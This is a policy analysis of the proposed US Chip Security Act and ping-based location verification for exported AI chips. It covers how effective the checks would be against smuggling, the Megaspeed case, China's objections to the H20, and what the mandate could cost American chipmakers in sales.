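Developers have tried ping-based verification on real AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that a "rudimentary version" worked on Nvidia H100s, and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also mentions a demonstration on H100s. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites prototypes too. All three sources may be describing the same project.

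Such a demonstration shows that an H100 can take part in the exchange. This is encouraging for older chips, because it suggests that the gap in Fleet Intelligence does not come from a fundamental limit of the hardware. But Avellar and Grunewald do not say how many chips the developers tested, how far the chips were from the landmark servers, or how large the errors were. Commerce would need those results to set a time limit. If the chips typically took 6 milliseconds longer than the distance required, the method would be adequate in Singapore, marginal in Bangkok and useless in Hanoi.

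The reported demonstrations used Nvidia chips. AMD's chips would also be subject to the mandate, and AMD would need its own software and tests.

Experts generally agree that the method is sound. The IAPS paper found that a software-only version seemed feasible and relatively cheap in the near future. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Representative Bill Foster said in May 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent technical experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

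Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had also told him privately that they could implement the safeguards. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that he did not ask them why Nvidia was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

Foster is a sponsor of the bill and the only source for this conversation, but he has designed chips himself and is unlikely to have misunderstood a technical answer. His account also matches what Nvidia told Reuters on the record a year earlier, when it confirmed that it had built software to indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia's statement is better evidence for the basic method, and Foster's account adds little to it. Neither shows how often the check would fail in a busy data centre or how well it would resist tampering.

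The Semiconductor Industry Association's description of the technology as "untested" is therefore too strong if it refers to the method, though much easier to defend if it means a worldwide system.

### From a demonstration to thousands of data centres

A worldwide system would have to deal with different chips, owners, firewalls and internet connections. Even a low failure rate would create a lot of work. Suppose the system had to check one million chips every week. If 0.1 per cent failed for innocent reasons, someone would have to account for 1,000 chips a week. At 5 per cent, the number would be 50,000, and a few hundred smuggled chips would be hard to spot among them.

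Alphabet, Google's parent company, may have the most relevant experience. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet uses similar technology to locate its own AI chips across its data centres and protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. If so, the technology can work in a large company. But Alphabet designs the chips, owns the buildings and controls the network between them, whereas Nvidia would have to check chips in buildings owned by thousands of other companies.

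Fleet Intelligence comes closer to those conditions because its users run more than 100,000 GPUs in their own data centres. It shows that Nvidia can collect signed data from chips it no longer owns. But until Nvidia introduced its requirement for neoclouds, users installed the software by choice and had little reason to interfere with it.

GeoComply, which sells location checks, is more confident. In *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, written with ASF, it argues that technology already in use could be adapted for AI chips. It proposes combining timed replies with checks on each chip's identity. But GeoComply hopes to enter this market, and experience with other devices does not show how the system would perform inside secured data centres.

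Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* disagrees, calling real-time tracking "simply not feasible at scale". It argues that chips are buried in servers and complicated infrastructure, and that interpreting their locations would require a vast system and reliable international cooperation. This is a fair objection to tracking every chip continuously, but a weaker one to a weekly ping that only has to show that a chip is outside China, which requires neither a precise address nor constant contact.

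CSET takes a position between those of the vendors and the critics. Its researchers judge ping-based verification feasible at a "non-trivial cost", but they would start with a flexible mandate that lets companies develop and test their own methods. BIS could then require the best method or continue to let companies choose. Such a trial would supply the missing evidence, especially if BIS published the failure rates.

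### Resistance to a determined adversary

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that smugglers could evade ping-based verification. A smuggler could slow down the replies, which would hide the chip's location but also produce a failed check that an investigator would want to follow up. A smuggler could also use unusually fast private connections to make a distant chip seem closer.

Fast connections can remove the delay that an ordinary internet route adds, but they cannot carry a signal faster than light. They are a danger when the system's operator bases the delay limit on normal internet delays. Around Singapore, the operator can avoid this danger by basing the limit on the speed of light, because China is far away. Near Hanoi, that limit might be too strict for many honest data centres to meet, and a looser one would make evasion easier for smugglers.

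Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry of where each chip is supposed to be and more landmark servers near high-risk countries. Both measures would make deception harder, but neither would help if the smuggler had obtained the chip's key, because a different machine could then produce genuine signatures.

Several researchers regard the key as the main weakness. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location, and that chips probably need better protection against tampering. They were considering treaties between governments, where the opponent might be a well-funded state with the chips in its own laboratories. A reseller in Bangkok who wants to move a few hundred servers has far fewer resources, but the buyers are in China, and the largest could afford specialist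 help.

The deterrent effect would depend largely on whether an attack had to be repeated for every chip. If a laboratory needed several weeks to extract each key, the cost might deter anyone from smuggling thousands of chips. But if a firmware flaw exposed the keys of a whole generation, one successful attack could be enough to defeat the check on all of those chips, and the chipmaker would have to fix the flaw before anyone could trust their replies again.

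The system could also be harder to tamper with if it did not rely on a stored key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 per cent of the chips in small tests. To replace keys in a worldwide system, the method would have to tell millions of chips apart and still recognise each one after years of heavy use.

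## Would the permitted checks detect smuggling?

The checks would probably expose large diversions by buyers that stay in business, though often only after the chips had reached China. They would work less well against small purchases and buyers that disappear after one order. Detection also depends heavily on which check Commerce accepts, because a yearly visit, a company's signed statement and a weekly ping reveal different things at different speeds.

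The most thorough comparison of the options is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They conclude that location verification would help BIS by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, but they think its shortcomings "have received insufficient attention to date".

### How CSET compared the methods

Of the methods CSET's researchers compared, only pings and in-person inspections met all four criteria (verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability). Feldgoise told Tavenner that the others, including inspections by video and by mail, all fell short on security, and that some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

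CSET recommends that BIS start by accepting any method that meets all four criteria. For now, companies could then choose between pings and in-person inspections. The bill's June 2026 text is looser because it would also let Commerce accept attestations. These usually rely on a company's own inventory records, and inventory tools were among the methods that failed CSET's test.

Avellar and Grunewald similarly rate pings and on-site inspections as highly effective but video inspections as only moderately so, partly because an operator could use AI to fabricate the video. They also rate highly "random return requests", in which the owner must send back selected chips at short notice. This resembles the mail-in inspection that CSET rejected. An owner whose chips are in China would struggle to return the ones requested, but might put the requested chips' serial numbers on others, as smugglers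 have done before inspections.

CSET compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In-person inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. That is a strong result, but any such model has to assume how often smugglers would defeat each check, and nobody has yet used pings against smugglers on a large scale. The comparison also leaves out how useful the evidence would be to a prosecutor.

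Much of the difference probably comes from how the costs build up. If an inspection cost $30,000 at every site, it would cost $30 a chip at a site with 1,000 chips but $3,750 a chip at a site with a single eight-chip server, and each further visit would cost the same again. A ping system needs software and landmark servers from the start, but each additional chip then adds little cost apart from following up failed checks. CSET therefore expects pings to scale better as companies install more chips. Its preferred system, described in its summary of the cost study, combines pings with a small number of physical inspections.

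CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip should be and to report when it is somewhere else. BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party could do this, and the same body would stay responsible each time the chip was sold, so that a sale did not become a chance to lose track of it. The June text would allow but not require Commerce to set this up.

### Audits, attestations and pings compared

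| | Site audit | Attestation | Ping |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The machines in a building on the day of the visit | The company's own records and controls | A working chip's identity and its greatest possible distance from a server |
| How soon a missing chip comes to light | At the next visit, which could be a year away | At the next statement, if the company looks and is honest | Within days or weeks, once the chip has started answering |
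| Who could deceive it | An operator with dummies, false labels or advance notice | Managers, or employees who mislead them | Anyone who has the chip's secret key or controls its firmware or the landmark server |
| Cost | Recurs with every visit and is highest per chip at small sites | Low if the company already keeps good inventories | Mostly fixed, with little added for each chip |
| Evidence for an investigator | Photographs, labels, serial numbers and witnesses | A signed statement, which is a violation if false | Signed and timed records of the chip's last replies |

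Whether an audit detects smuggling depends on the inspector's methods. The Super Micro defendants relabeled dummy servers, and Avellar and Grunewald note that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet against names the company submitted in advance, and to test whether the equipment works.

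Suppose the owner of the Johor data centre has sold eight of its 125 servers to China and put dummies in their place. An inspector who only counts boxes will still find 125. One who picks 10 servers at random and switches them on has about a 50 per cent chance of finding a dummy, and testing 30 raises the chance to about 90 per cent. If the owner had replaced half of the servers, testing 10 would almost certainly be enough, so a small random sample can expose large-scale smuggling but may miss the loss of a few servers.

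Attestations make the most sense for large American cloud companies, which would risk their future chip supply by smuggling. But the person who signs one may not know it is false. In the Super Micro case, false documents allegedly supported the orders inside the company, and an executive could similarly mislead colleagues who prepare an attestation. A false attestation would at least help prosecutors, who could charge a violation without finding the chips if they could show that the company knew the statement was false.

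Pings are much faster than either alternative, and a dummy cannot pass one. But a signed reply shows only that a particular chip was working within a certain distance of Singapore, not who was using it or whether someone was preparing to ship it. An investigator would need documents, witnesses or a visit to learn that.

### Nvidia's own checks and Megaspeed

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, show some limits of leaving audits to sellers. Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed as a prospective customer in 2023. At the time, Megaspeed reported no revenue and its ownership had just passed to an apparent shell company, according to a congressional aide quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told two House committees that the review "did not find any red flags".

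Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation.

Teter testified under oath on 2 December 2026, and the committees released a transcript five days later. ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026) reports that Nvidia began post-shipment checks in 2025, shortly before a newspaper questioned in October whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia's team could not get into one site in Malaysia. Teter said this led him to put Megaspeed on Nvidia's "no-sell" list.

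Accounts differ on who kept the team out. ABC News reports that the Malaysian government did, while The Straits Times reports that Megaspeed denied access. *What Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) gives the most specific explanation and cites the transcript page by page. It reports that the team heard that officials in Malaysia were inspecting the site themselves and did not want anyone to move the equipment. The difference matters because a customer that turns away an inspector may be hiding something, but it may have had no say if officials were inspecting its site.

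The date of the block is also in dispute. Teter said he ordered it in October 2025 and could not recall an earlier one. The government's joint statement puts it in June. According to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026), Jensen Huang also put it in June and told senators that Megaspeed had resisted inspections. Commerce's request for records may have prompted the block if it came in June, a month after the request. An October block would mean that Nvidia was still willing to supply Megaspeed four months after American agents had inspected it.

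Nvidia did not tell the US government about the block. It also did not automatically tell every server maker that uses its chips, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). A server maker that did not know about the block could have kept supplying Megaspeed. The optional reporting duty in the June text could close part of this gap if Commerce adopted it.

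A reporting duty would also need a clear threshold. Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips, enough to fill about six servers, as a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. If sellers overlooked 50 missing chips at every customer, two customers could have supplied those 56 chips without being reported.

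The Megaspeed case does not yet show that Nvidia's checks found smuggling. Teter told the committees that he still did not know whether Megaspeed had diverted chips, and he could not remember how many servers were unaccounted for. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The Justice Department still described the matter as an investigation in November 2026, 17 months after American and Singaporean officials visited the company.

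Nvidia had some leverage because it could refuse a customer's next order. But it could not force a customer to let it into a building, and it had a commercial reason to accept the customer's explanation. An independent auditor would have less reason to be lenient, but it would also need the owner or the local authorities to let it in.

### When a chip stops answering

Smugglers could disconnect chips from the ping system. Supporters of location verification reply that a chip that stops responding is a lead. The CNAS researchers who recommended the technology in 2025 described it as a way for owners to prove that a chip is not in China. On that view, owners have to explain any chip that does not respond. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the checks would help regulators direct their limited resources to suspicious activity.

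This reply is sound but limited, because BIS should expect almost no responses from smuggled chips. A company in Shenzhen can train AI models on 1,000 smuggled chips while blocking all their messages to landmark servers. The chips would keep working because the June text does not direct Commerce to require anything that would disable them. BIS would learn which chips had stopped responding, who was supposed to have them and when they last replied, but not where they were.

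Many smuggled chips would never have responded to a location check. Prosecutors allege that a logistics firm repacked the Super Micro servers and sent them on to China, so the Southeast Asian buyer may never have switched them on. A system that waits for a chip's first response could treat such chips as warehouse stock indefinitely. Commerce could prevent this by setting a deadline for the first response, such as 60 days after delivery.

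If servers had been required to respond to pings by a deadline, the pings could have produced a strong lead in the Super Micro case. The buyer would have had to explain why large numbers of servers had never responded, and the dummy servers could not have responded in their place.

Many chips going silent together is more informative than one silent chip, which may only be broken. If 125 servers stop responding on the same night, the cause could be a power cut. If they are still silent two weeks later, a power cut is less likely, and BIS or an auditor can ask to see them running. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar sequence, with pings first and video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

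The lead, like BIS's other threats, is most useful when the buyer wants more chips. A shell company that has sold its only shipment can close its office and ignore the request, which leaves investigators to pursue its directors and whoever arranged the sale.

Someone must also report the lead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund tells critics that companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would limit government surveillance but let the seller decide what counts as credible. Teter's answer about the 50 Blackwell chips gives Commerce good reason to set that threshold itself.

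### What a chip's location does not reveal

Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore. An American firm might be using it for cloud services, or a middleman linked to China might be using it, together with many others, to train AI models. An audit, an attestation and a ping would produce the same result in both cases, because the chip is where it should be.

Chips exported before the mandate takes effect would mostly escape the checks too. Owners of chips already in China would not volunteer them for a ping or an audit. Smugglers would have up to a year's notice of the first rule, so they could buy chips early. Commerce could ask foreign owners about older chips, but a smuggler could lie or not reply.

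A smuggler who buys servers inside the United States could also avoid the mandate, which applies only when a product moves to or within a foreign country. The law would require a check on a server exported from California, but someone exporting it without a licence is unlikely to arrange the check. Software that the chipmaker installed on every chip might still report the server missing if the server's American owner had to take part, but the June text does not require owners to do so.

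Data centres that keep their chips offline would need audits or attestations instead of pings, so a theft there could go unnoticed for longer. If Commerce granted this exception too easily, smugglers would have a reason to claim it.

Because some H200s are sold legally to China, location alone cannot show whether an H200 in Shanghai was smuggled. Only comparing its serial number or secret key with a record of licensed sales would show that. Location is even less useful for detecting when a licensed chip passes from one Chinese company to another. Teter said he was not aware of any Nvidia checks inside China on who was using the H200s, according to AsiaOne. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary says that, when asked about two reported front companies, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered.

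The checks would cover only chips subject to US export controls. A data centre in China could use Huawei processors in place of American chips it could not get, and the checks would not detect them. The mandate could therefore expose smuggling while China's total computing power continued to grow.

### Detection, deterrence and recovery

The bill's checks would mainly help detect smuggling, by showing that a chip is missing or in the wrong place. They would do less to deter smugglers by raising their risk or costs, or to get the chips back. Feldgoise told Tavenner that enforcement cannot prevent all smuggling and that the broad aim is to find and disrupt large rings, which reduces future diversion.

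The sooner a check detects smuggling, the more shipments BIS can stop. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If the shipments were evenly spaced, about 1,300 chips left each month. With a 60-day deadline for the first ping, the first alarm would have come after about 2,700 chips had left, and BIS might have stopped the other 5,300 if it had heard promptly and acted at once. A yearly audit could have come after all 8,000 were gone.

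Deterrence is much harder to estimate, and Feldgoise calls the exact amount "unknowable". Smugglers would have to pay for new shell companies, better dummies or technical attacks on the chips. Some would give up, but others would make smaller purchases through more buyers, each of which would disappear before its first check was due.

Small-scale smuggling already exists. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or roughly $270,000 each. A check after delivery does little against a buyer that makes one such purchase. The seller has a better chance of preventing the sale by first asking who owns the company and whether its business needs the chips. Nvidia's review of Megaspeed shows that such questions help only if the seller takes the answers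 seriously.

Recovering the chips is the least likely result. American officials cannot seize chips once they are in China, and the chips will keep working there. Officials may be able to seize chips still in a warehouse in Malaysia or Singapore, if the local authorities help and the alarm comes early enough.

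## Would the mandate cost American chipmakers customers?

American chipmakers would probably lose few customers outside China in the mandate's first years, because buyers who disliked location checks would have few alternatives. China is different because Beijing has already cited American plans for location tracking as a reason to distrust Nvidia's chips, though it had other reasons to discourage companies from buying them.

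The mandate would cause a lost sale only if three conditions were met. The buyer must object to the check Commerce requires strongly enough to give up the best chips on the market, and that check might be no more than a yearly audit. A supplier beyond the reach of US law must have enough good chips to sell. The buyer must also switch because of the check, and not because of price, a refused licence or pressure from its own government.

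### The dispute over the H20

In mid-July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, the weakened chip it had designed for China. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over concerns that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a device's normal security.

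In its statement, the regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for "tracking and location" features, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It also claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and shutting down chips was already mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

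Any fines that followed the summons would have been small, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for the company. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. China opened one into the American memory chip maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company in May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. According to Geopolitechs, Nvidia could well face the same treatment if Washington kept pushing for location checks.

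Nvidia replied in early August with a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., a former US government cybersecurity official (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). The company published the post in English and Chinese (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*). Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

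Chinese orders for the H20 did not recover. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when Washington first restricted the chip. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that large orders had not come in because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

The Chip Security Act probably explains little of that collapse. When the regulator acted, the bill was less than three months old and no committee had approved it. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the control thresholds, so the mandate might not have covered it. Chinese opinion was also turning against the chip for other reasons. According to Geopolitechs, scepticism rose sharply after Howard Lutnick and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, publicly dismissed the H20 as outdated and said that selling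 it would help hold back Huawei. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips to avoid foreign backdoors.

Micron failed Beijing's review two years before anyone in Congress proposed tracking AI chips. In 2026 Beijing restricted imports of the H200, although no American law required the chip to report its location. The bill gave the regulator a convenient argument and may have made some Chinese buyers more suspicious, but Beijing would probably have steered them towards domestic chips anyway.

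The act could still affect sales to China directly. The June 2026 text does not exempt chips sold there under a licence, so an H200 exported to China would need some accepted form of location verification. Beijing might tolerate a review of the seller's paperwork but would probably object if chips in Chinese data centres had to respond to an American server. Commerce could avoid that objection by choosing a different check for China.

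Little of Nvidia's current revenue is at stake. The $2.4 billion of licensed products it sold to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was about 2 per cent of its revenue, and its forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter excludes China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). A larger market could reopen if Beijing changed its policy, but the AI Overwatch Act might then block sales of Nvidia's better chips there.

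### Reporting a location and controlling a chip

The H20 dispute mixed up three functions that carry different risks for a buyer.

| Function | What the chip does | Could an outsider use it to stop the chip working? | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Signs a reply to a timed message | No | Accepts it as one of several checks |
| Geofencing | Stops or slows down outside a permitted area | Yes, by changing the area or faking the location | Does not direct Commerce to require it, but does not forbid it |
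| Kill switch | Shuts down on a remote command | Yes | Same as for geofencing |

Reber's post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, is mainly about the third. He argued that any built-in way to disable a chip creates a single point of failure, because whoever steals the credentials or finds a flaw can use it too. Nvidia's chips run in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so the harm could be serious. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

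His historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip introduced by the US National Security Agency in 1993 that let the government read users' messages with stored spare keys. Researchers found flaws that could let attackers tamper with the system, and users lost confidence in it. The precedent is relevant to foreign trust because buyers disliked the government's access even though they knew about it. But a location check reveals much less than the Clipper Chip did, since it shows only which chip is responding and roughly how far away it is, not what users write.

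Supporters of location checks can reply that a chip can send a signed answer to a landmark server without giving the server any control over the chip. An attacker who took over the server could collect or falsify locations but would have no command to turn a chip off.

That answers the objection about kill switches well, but some risk remains. Software that accepts outside messages can contain a bug that an attacker might exploit to do more than request a signature. Engineers can reduce the danger by keeping the program small, letting outside experts inspect it and isolating it from the customer's work. Buyers who wanted no new code would need Commerce to accept audits instead.

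Reber did not rule out this kind of software. The closest his post came to discussing tracking was the "find my phone" feature on smartphones, though Tom's Hardware presented the post as a call to drop proposals for hardware-level tracking as well as kill switches. He considered the feature acceptable because it is optional software that the user controls. A legal mandate would not be optional, so it would fail his test even if it involved no backdoor.

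Buyers also have to consider future requirements, since some of the stronger mechanisms Commerce would review from 2028 could restrict what a chip does. Any new requirement would apply only when someone exported, re-exported or transferred a chip. A data centre could therefore keep its existing chips unchanged, but might have to add the new mechanism before reselling them.

### What buyers outside China have accepted

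Two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, have already had to meet security and reporting requirements to get American chips. These deals are evidence that wealthy buyers with ambitious plans will accept American oversight to get the best chips. They are weaker evidence that such buyers would accept location checks by ping, since a company may be happy to file reports but unwilling to let its machines respond to a foreign server.

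Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds outside the United States is closer to the mandate. *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool for verifying the identity and location of GPUs. According to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026), it uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. If so, the tool no longer relies entirely on operators' reports, and foreign cloud companies must now accept something much like ping-based verification to do business with Nvidia.

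Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must reportedly join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The monitoring software is free, and the new compliance measures particularly affect partners that do business in Malaysia and Singapore (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

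Nvidia knows these customers better than anyone in Congress does, and it evidently expects to keep most of them. But it announced the requirement under heavy political pressure, so it may have been willing to lose a few. In early December 2026 the requirement was only days old, too new for cancelled orders to show up in Nvidia's sales.

Governments may view the mandate differently from local companies. Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that anyone exporting or transshipping American AI chips through the country would need a permit, so Malaysian officials have their own reason to want to know where the chips go. But they may not want the US government to hold a record of every chip in Malaysia, and they might prefer to carry out the inspections themselves.

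Chinese experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) said that backdoor risks in Nvidia's chips, if proved, would deal a huge blow to its business around the world. A secret backdoor probably would, but a check that Commerce describes in a published rule and that outside engineers can examine should do much less damage.

### What they could buy instead

A buyer could not avoid the mandate by switching from Nvidia to AMD, because the law would cover both. The most obvious alternative is Huawei. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, against an estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million H20s. The Huawei figure is undated but matches a BIS estimate for 2025. It is too low for 2026. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

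Even if Huawei made 600,000 chips, it would have few left to export. If the best American chips are five times as powerful as Huawei's best, as Chris McGuire estimates, Huawei's planned output would match only about 120,000 of them. By May 2026, companies had applied to sell 3.4 million American chips to China, a rough indication of Chinese demand. The more firmly Beijing keeps American chips out, the more of Huawei's output Chinese companies will need, leaving less to sell in places such as Jakarta or Riyadh.

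Switching has other drawbacks. Most AI software runs best on Nvidia's chips, so a cloud company would have to adapt its programs and persuade its customers to do the same. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, so a buyer might lose access to American technology. European buyers would have a further difficulty, because several governments there have restricted Huawei's equipment in mobile networks on security grounds.

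These obstacles could shrink. If Huawei doubled its output every year and the gap in performance stopped growing, it could have chips to spare by the end of the decade, when Commerce might be introducing stronger mechanisms. Buyers who had resented the checks since 2027 could then switch to Huawei. Some might also design new data centres to work with several suppliers' chips, which would not reduce American sales at first but would make it easier to switch later.

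### Would verification increase exports?

Supporters of the bill predict instead that verified chips would win American companies more foreign sales. Their prediction also holds only if BIS is holding back sales because it fears diversion, BIS would allow more of them once it had better information, and chipmakers have extra chips to sell.

Recent policy is mixed evidence that BIS would do so. BIS relaxed its policy on H200 sales to China in January 2026 without requiring location checks, and its tighter rule for Malaysia and four other countries ten months later was only partly about diversion. The Gulf deals fit the supporters' case better, because Commerce approved large sales and imposed security conditions at the same time. But those sales were also part of the administration's diplomacy, which may have mattered more than the conditions.

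Supply could also limit the gain. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026 without any mandate, and the purchases it has committed to make from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes, a faster licence for a Malaysian data centre would mostly change who gets the chips. It would raise total sales only once supply caught up with demand.

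Two of the Action Fund's claims are also in tension. It warns that broad export restrictions push foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, but it also argues that Huawei can make very few of them. If Huawei has so few chips to sell, American restrictions cannot drive many buyers to it, and location checks cannot win many back.

The June text would do a little to bring about those gains. In its initial study, Commerce would have to "develop incentives" for companies to adopt the mechanisms. Quicker licences for verified shipments would be an obvious choice, but Commerce would not have to offer any particular incentive.

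### The waiver and the figures that would show harm

Huizenga's June text would require Commerce to assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are with American ones, but not to publish the assessment or send it to Congress. Because the assessment would compare the chips themselves, Commerce could find that Huawei's had improved without learning whether American chipmakers had lost sales because of location checks.

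The competitiveness waiver would let Commerce suspend a check that was doing serious damage. But it would come late, because one of its conditions is a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the mandate. By then some buyers would already have built data centres around those chips, and a waiver would not bring them back for several years. Nor would it change Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers. Commerce could respond faster by using its power to vary the mechanisms by region and company. If buyers in Indonesia objected to pings, for example, it could accept audits there without a waiver.

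Nvidia's total revenue would be a poor measure of harm from the mandate, because the company is growing so fast that it could lose a customer worth $2 billion a year and still report record sales. It took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, 103 per cent more than a year earlier. Its combined revenue from AI clouds, industrial customers and other enterprises is more relevant, and was $47.5 billion, up 195 per cent (secwatch.observer). That figure includes sales to the foreign neoclouds most likely to face location pings, but also sales to American companies that the mandate would not affect.

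The Commerce Department would need sales figures for each country where the chips end up, from AMD and other American designers as well as Nvidia. It could then compare countries where it required pings with similar countries where it accepted audits. If American sales fell by 10 per cent in the first group and rose by 20 per cent in the second, a jump in Huawei's sales in the first group over the same period would be strong evidence that the pings were driving buyers away. If Huawei's sales there did not rise, the cause might be slower licensing or a shortage of electricity. Records of cancelled orders would also help if they included the buyer's reason and the chip it bought instead.

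The November 2026 licensing rule will complicate any comparison that includes Malaysia or the other four countries it covers, since it could reduce sales there whether or not Congress passes the mandate. The comparison should exclude sales to China, because Beijing's import restrictions and the proposed Blackwell ban would affect those sales far more than location checks would.

Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds offers an earlier test. If foreign cloud companies strongly dislike location checks, some should start moving orders to AMD in 2027. That would show that buyers care about the checks, but it would overstate American companies' potential losses under the act, because the act would also require checks on AMD's chips.

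## What Commerce would have to do to carry out the mandate

The June 2026 text would give Commerce a year to carry out the mandate, and BIS would do most of the work. Before the first verified shipment could leave, BIS would have to choose the checks, decide which companies must perform them, set how often they run, define what counts as a failure, and build a system to receive the reports.

Avellar and Grunewald's paper is the closest thing to a manual for this work. They set out the steps for each method and say who could perform them: BIS, the exporter or owner, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS.

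### Choosing the checks

In Avellar and Grunewald's version of an on-site inspection, the data centre first sends in its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of its server racks and logs showing when the chips arrived. Inspectors compare a random sample of machines with the list, take photographs that record the time and place, and file a report that BIS can consult when it renews the company's licence. Because smugglers can forge serial numbers, they suggest strengthening the inspection by also getting a signed reply from a chip that is switched on.

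Either BIS or accredited auditors could do all of this, but BIS has few inspectors and no system for accrediting auditors. To set one up, it would have to write standards, vet firms and decide who pays them. If data centres chose their own auditors, the most lenient firms would probably get the most business, so BIS would do better to assign auditors itself.

Chipmakers would do most of the work for pings, though exporters or owners would start them when BIS asked. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over 500,000 chips, the higher server estimate is $25 per chip per year, which is trivial compared with the chip's price. But that excludes the staff needed to follow up failed pings, who could easily cost more than the servers.

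Random return requests would need a central register of chips, from which BIS or an auditor would pick serial numbers at random. The owner would then have 24 to 48 hours to send each selected chip to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Those offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The bill does not list this method, but Commerce could accept it under the general category for other mechanisms.

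The paper leaves some of the hardest choices to BIS. It does not specify how often chips should be pinged or how long a chip may stay silent before it fails the check. Its effectiveness ratings are based on the authors' judgement rather than tests, and they weighed costs without a formal model. They also acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on documents from the exporter or owner, who could falsify them.

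### Dividing the work among companies

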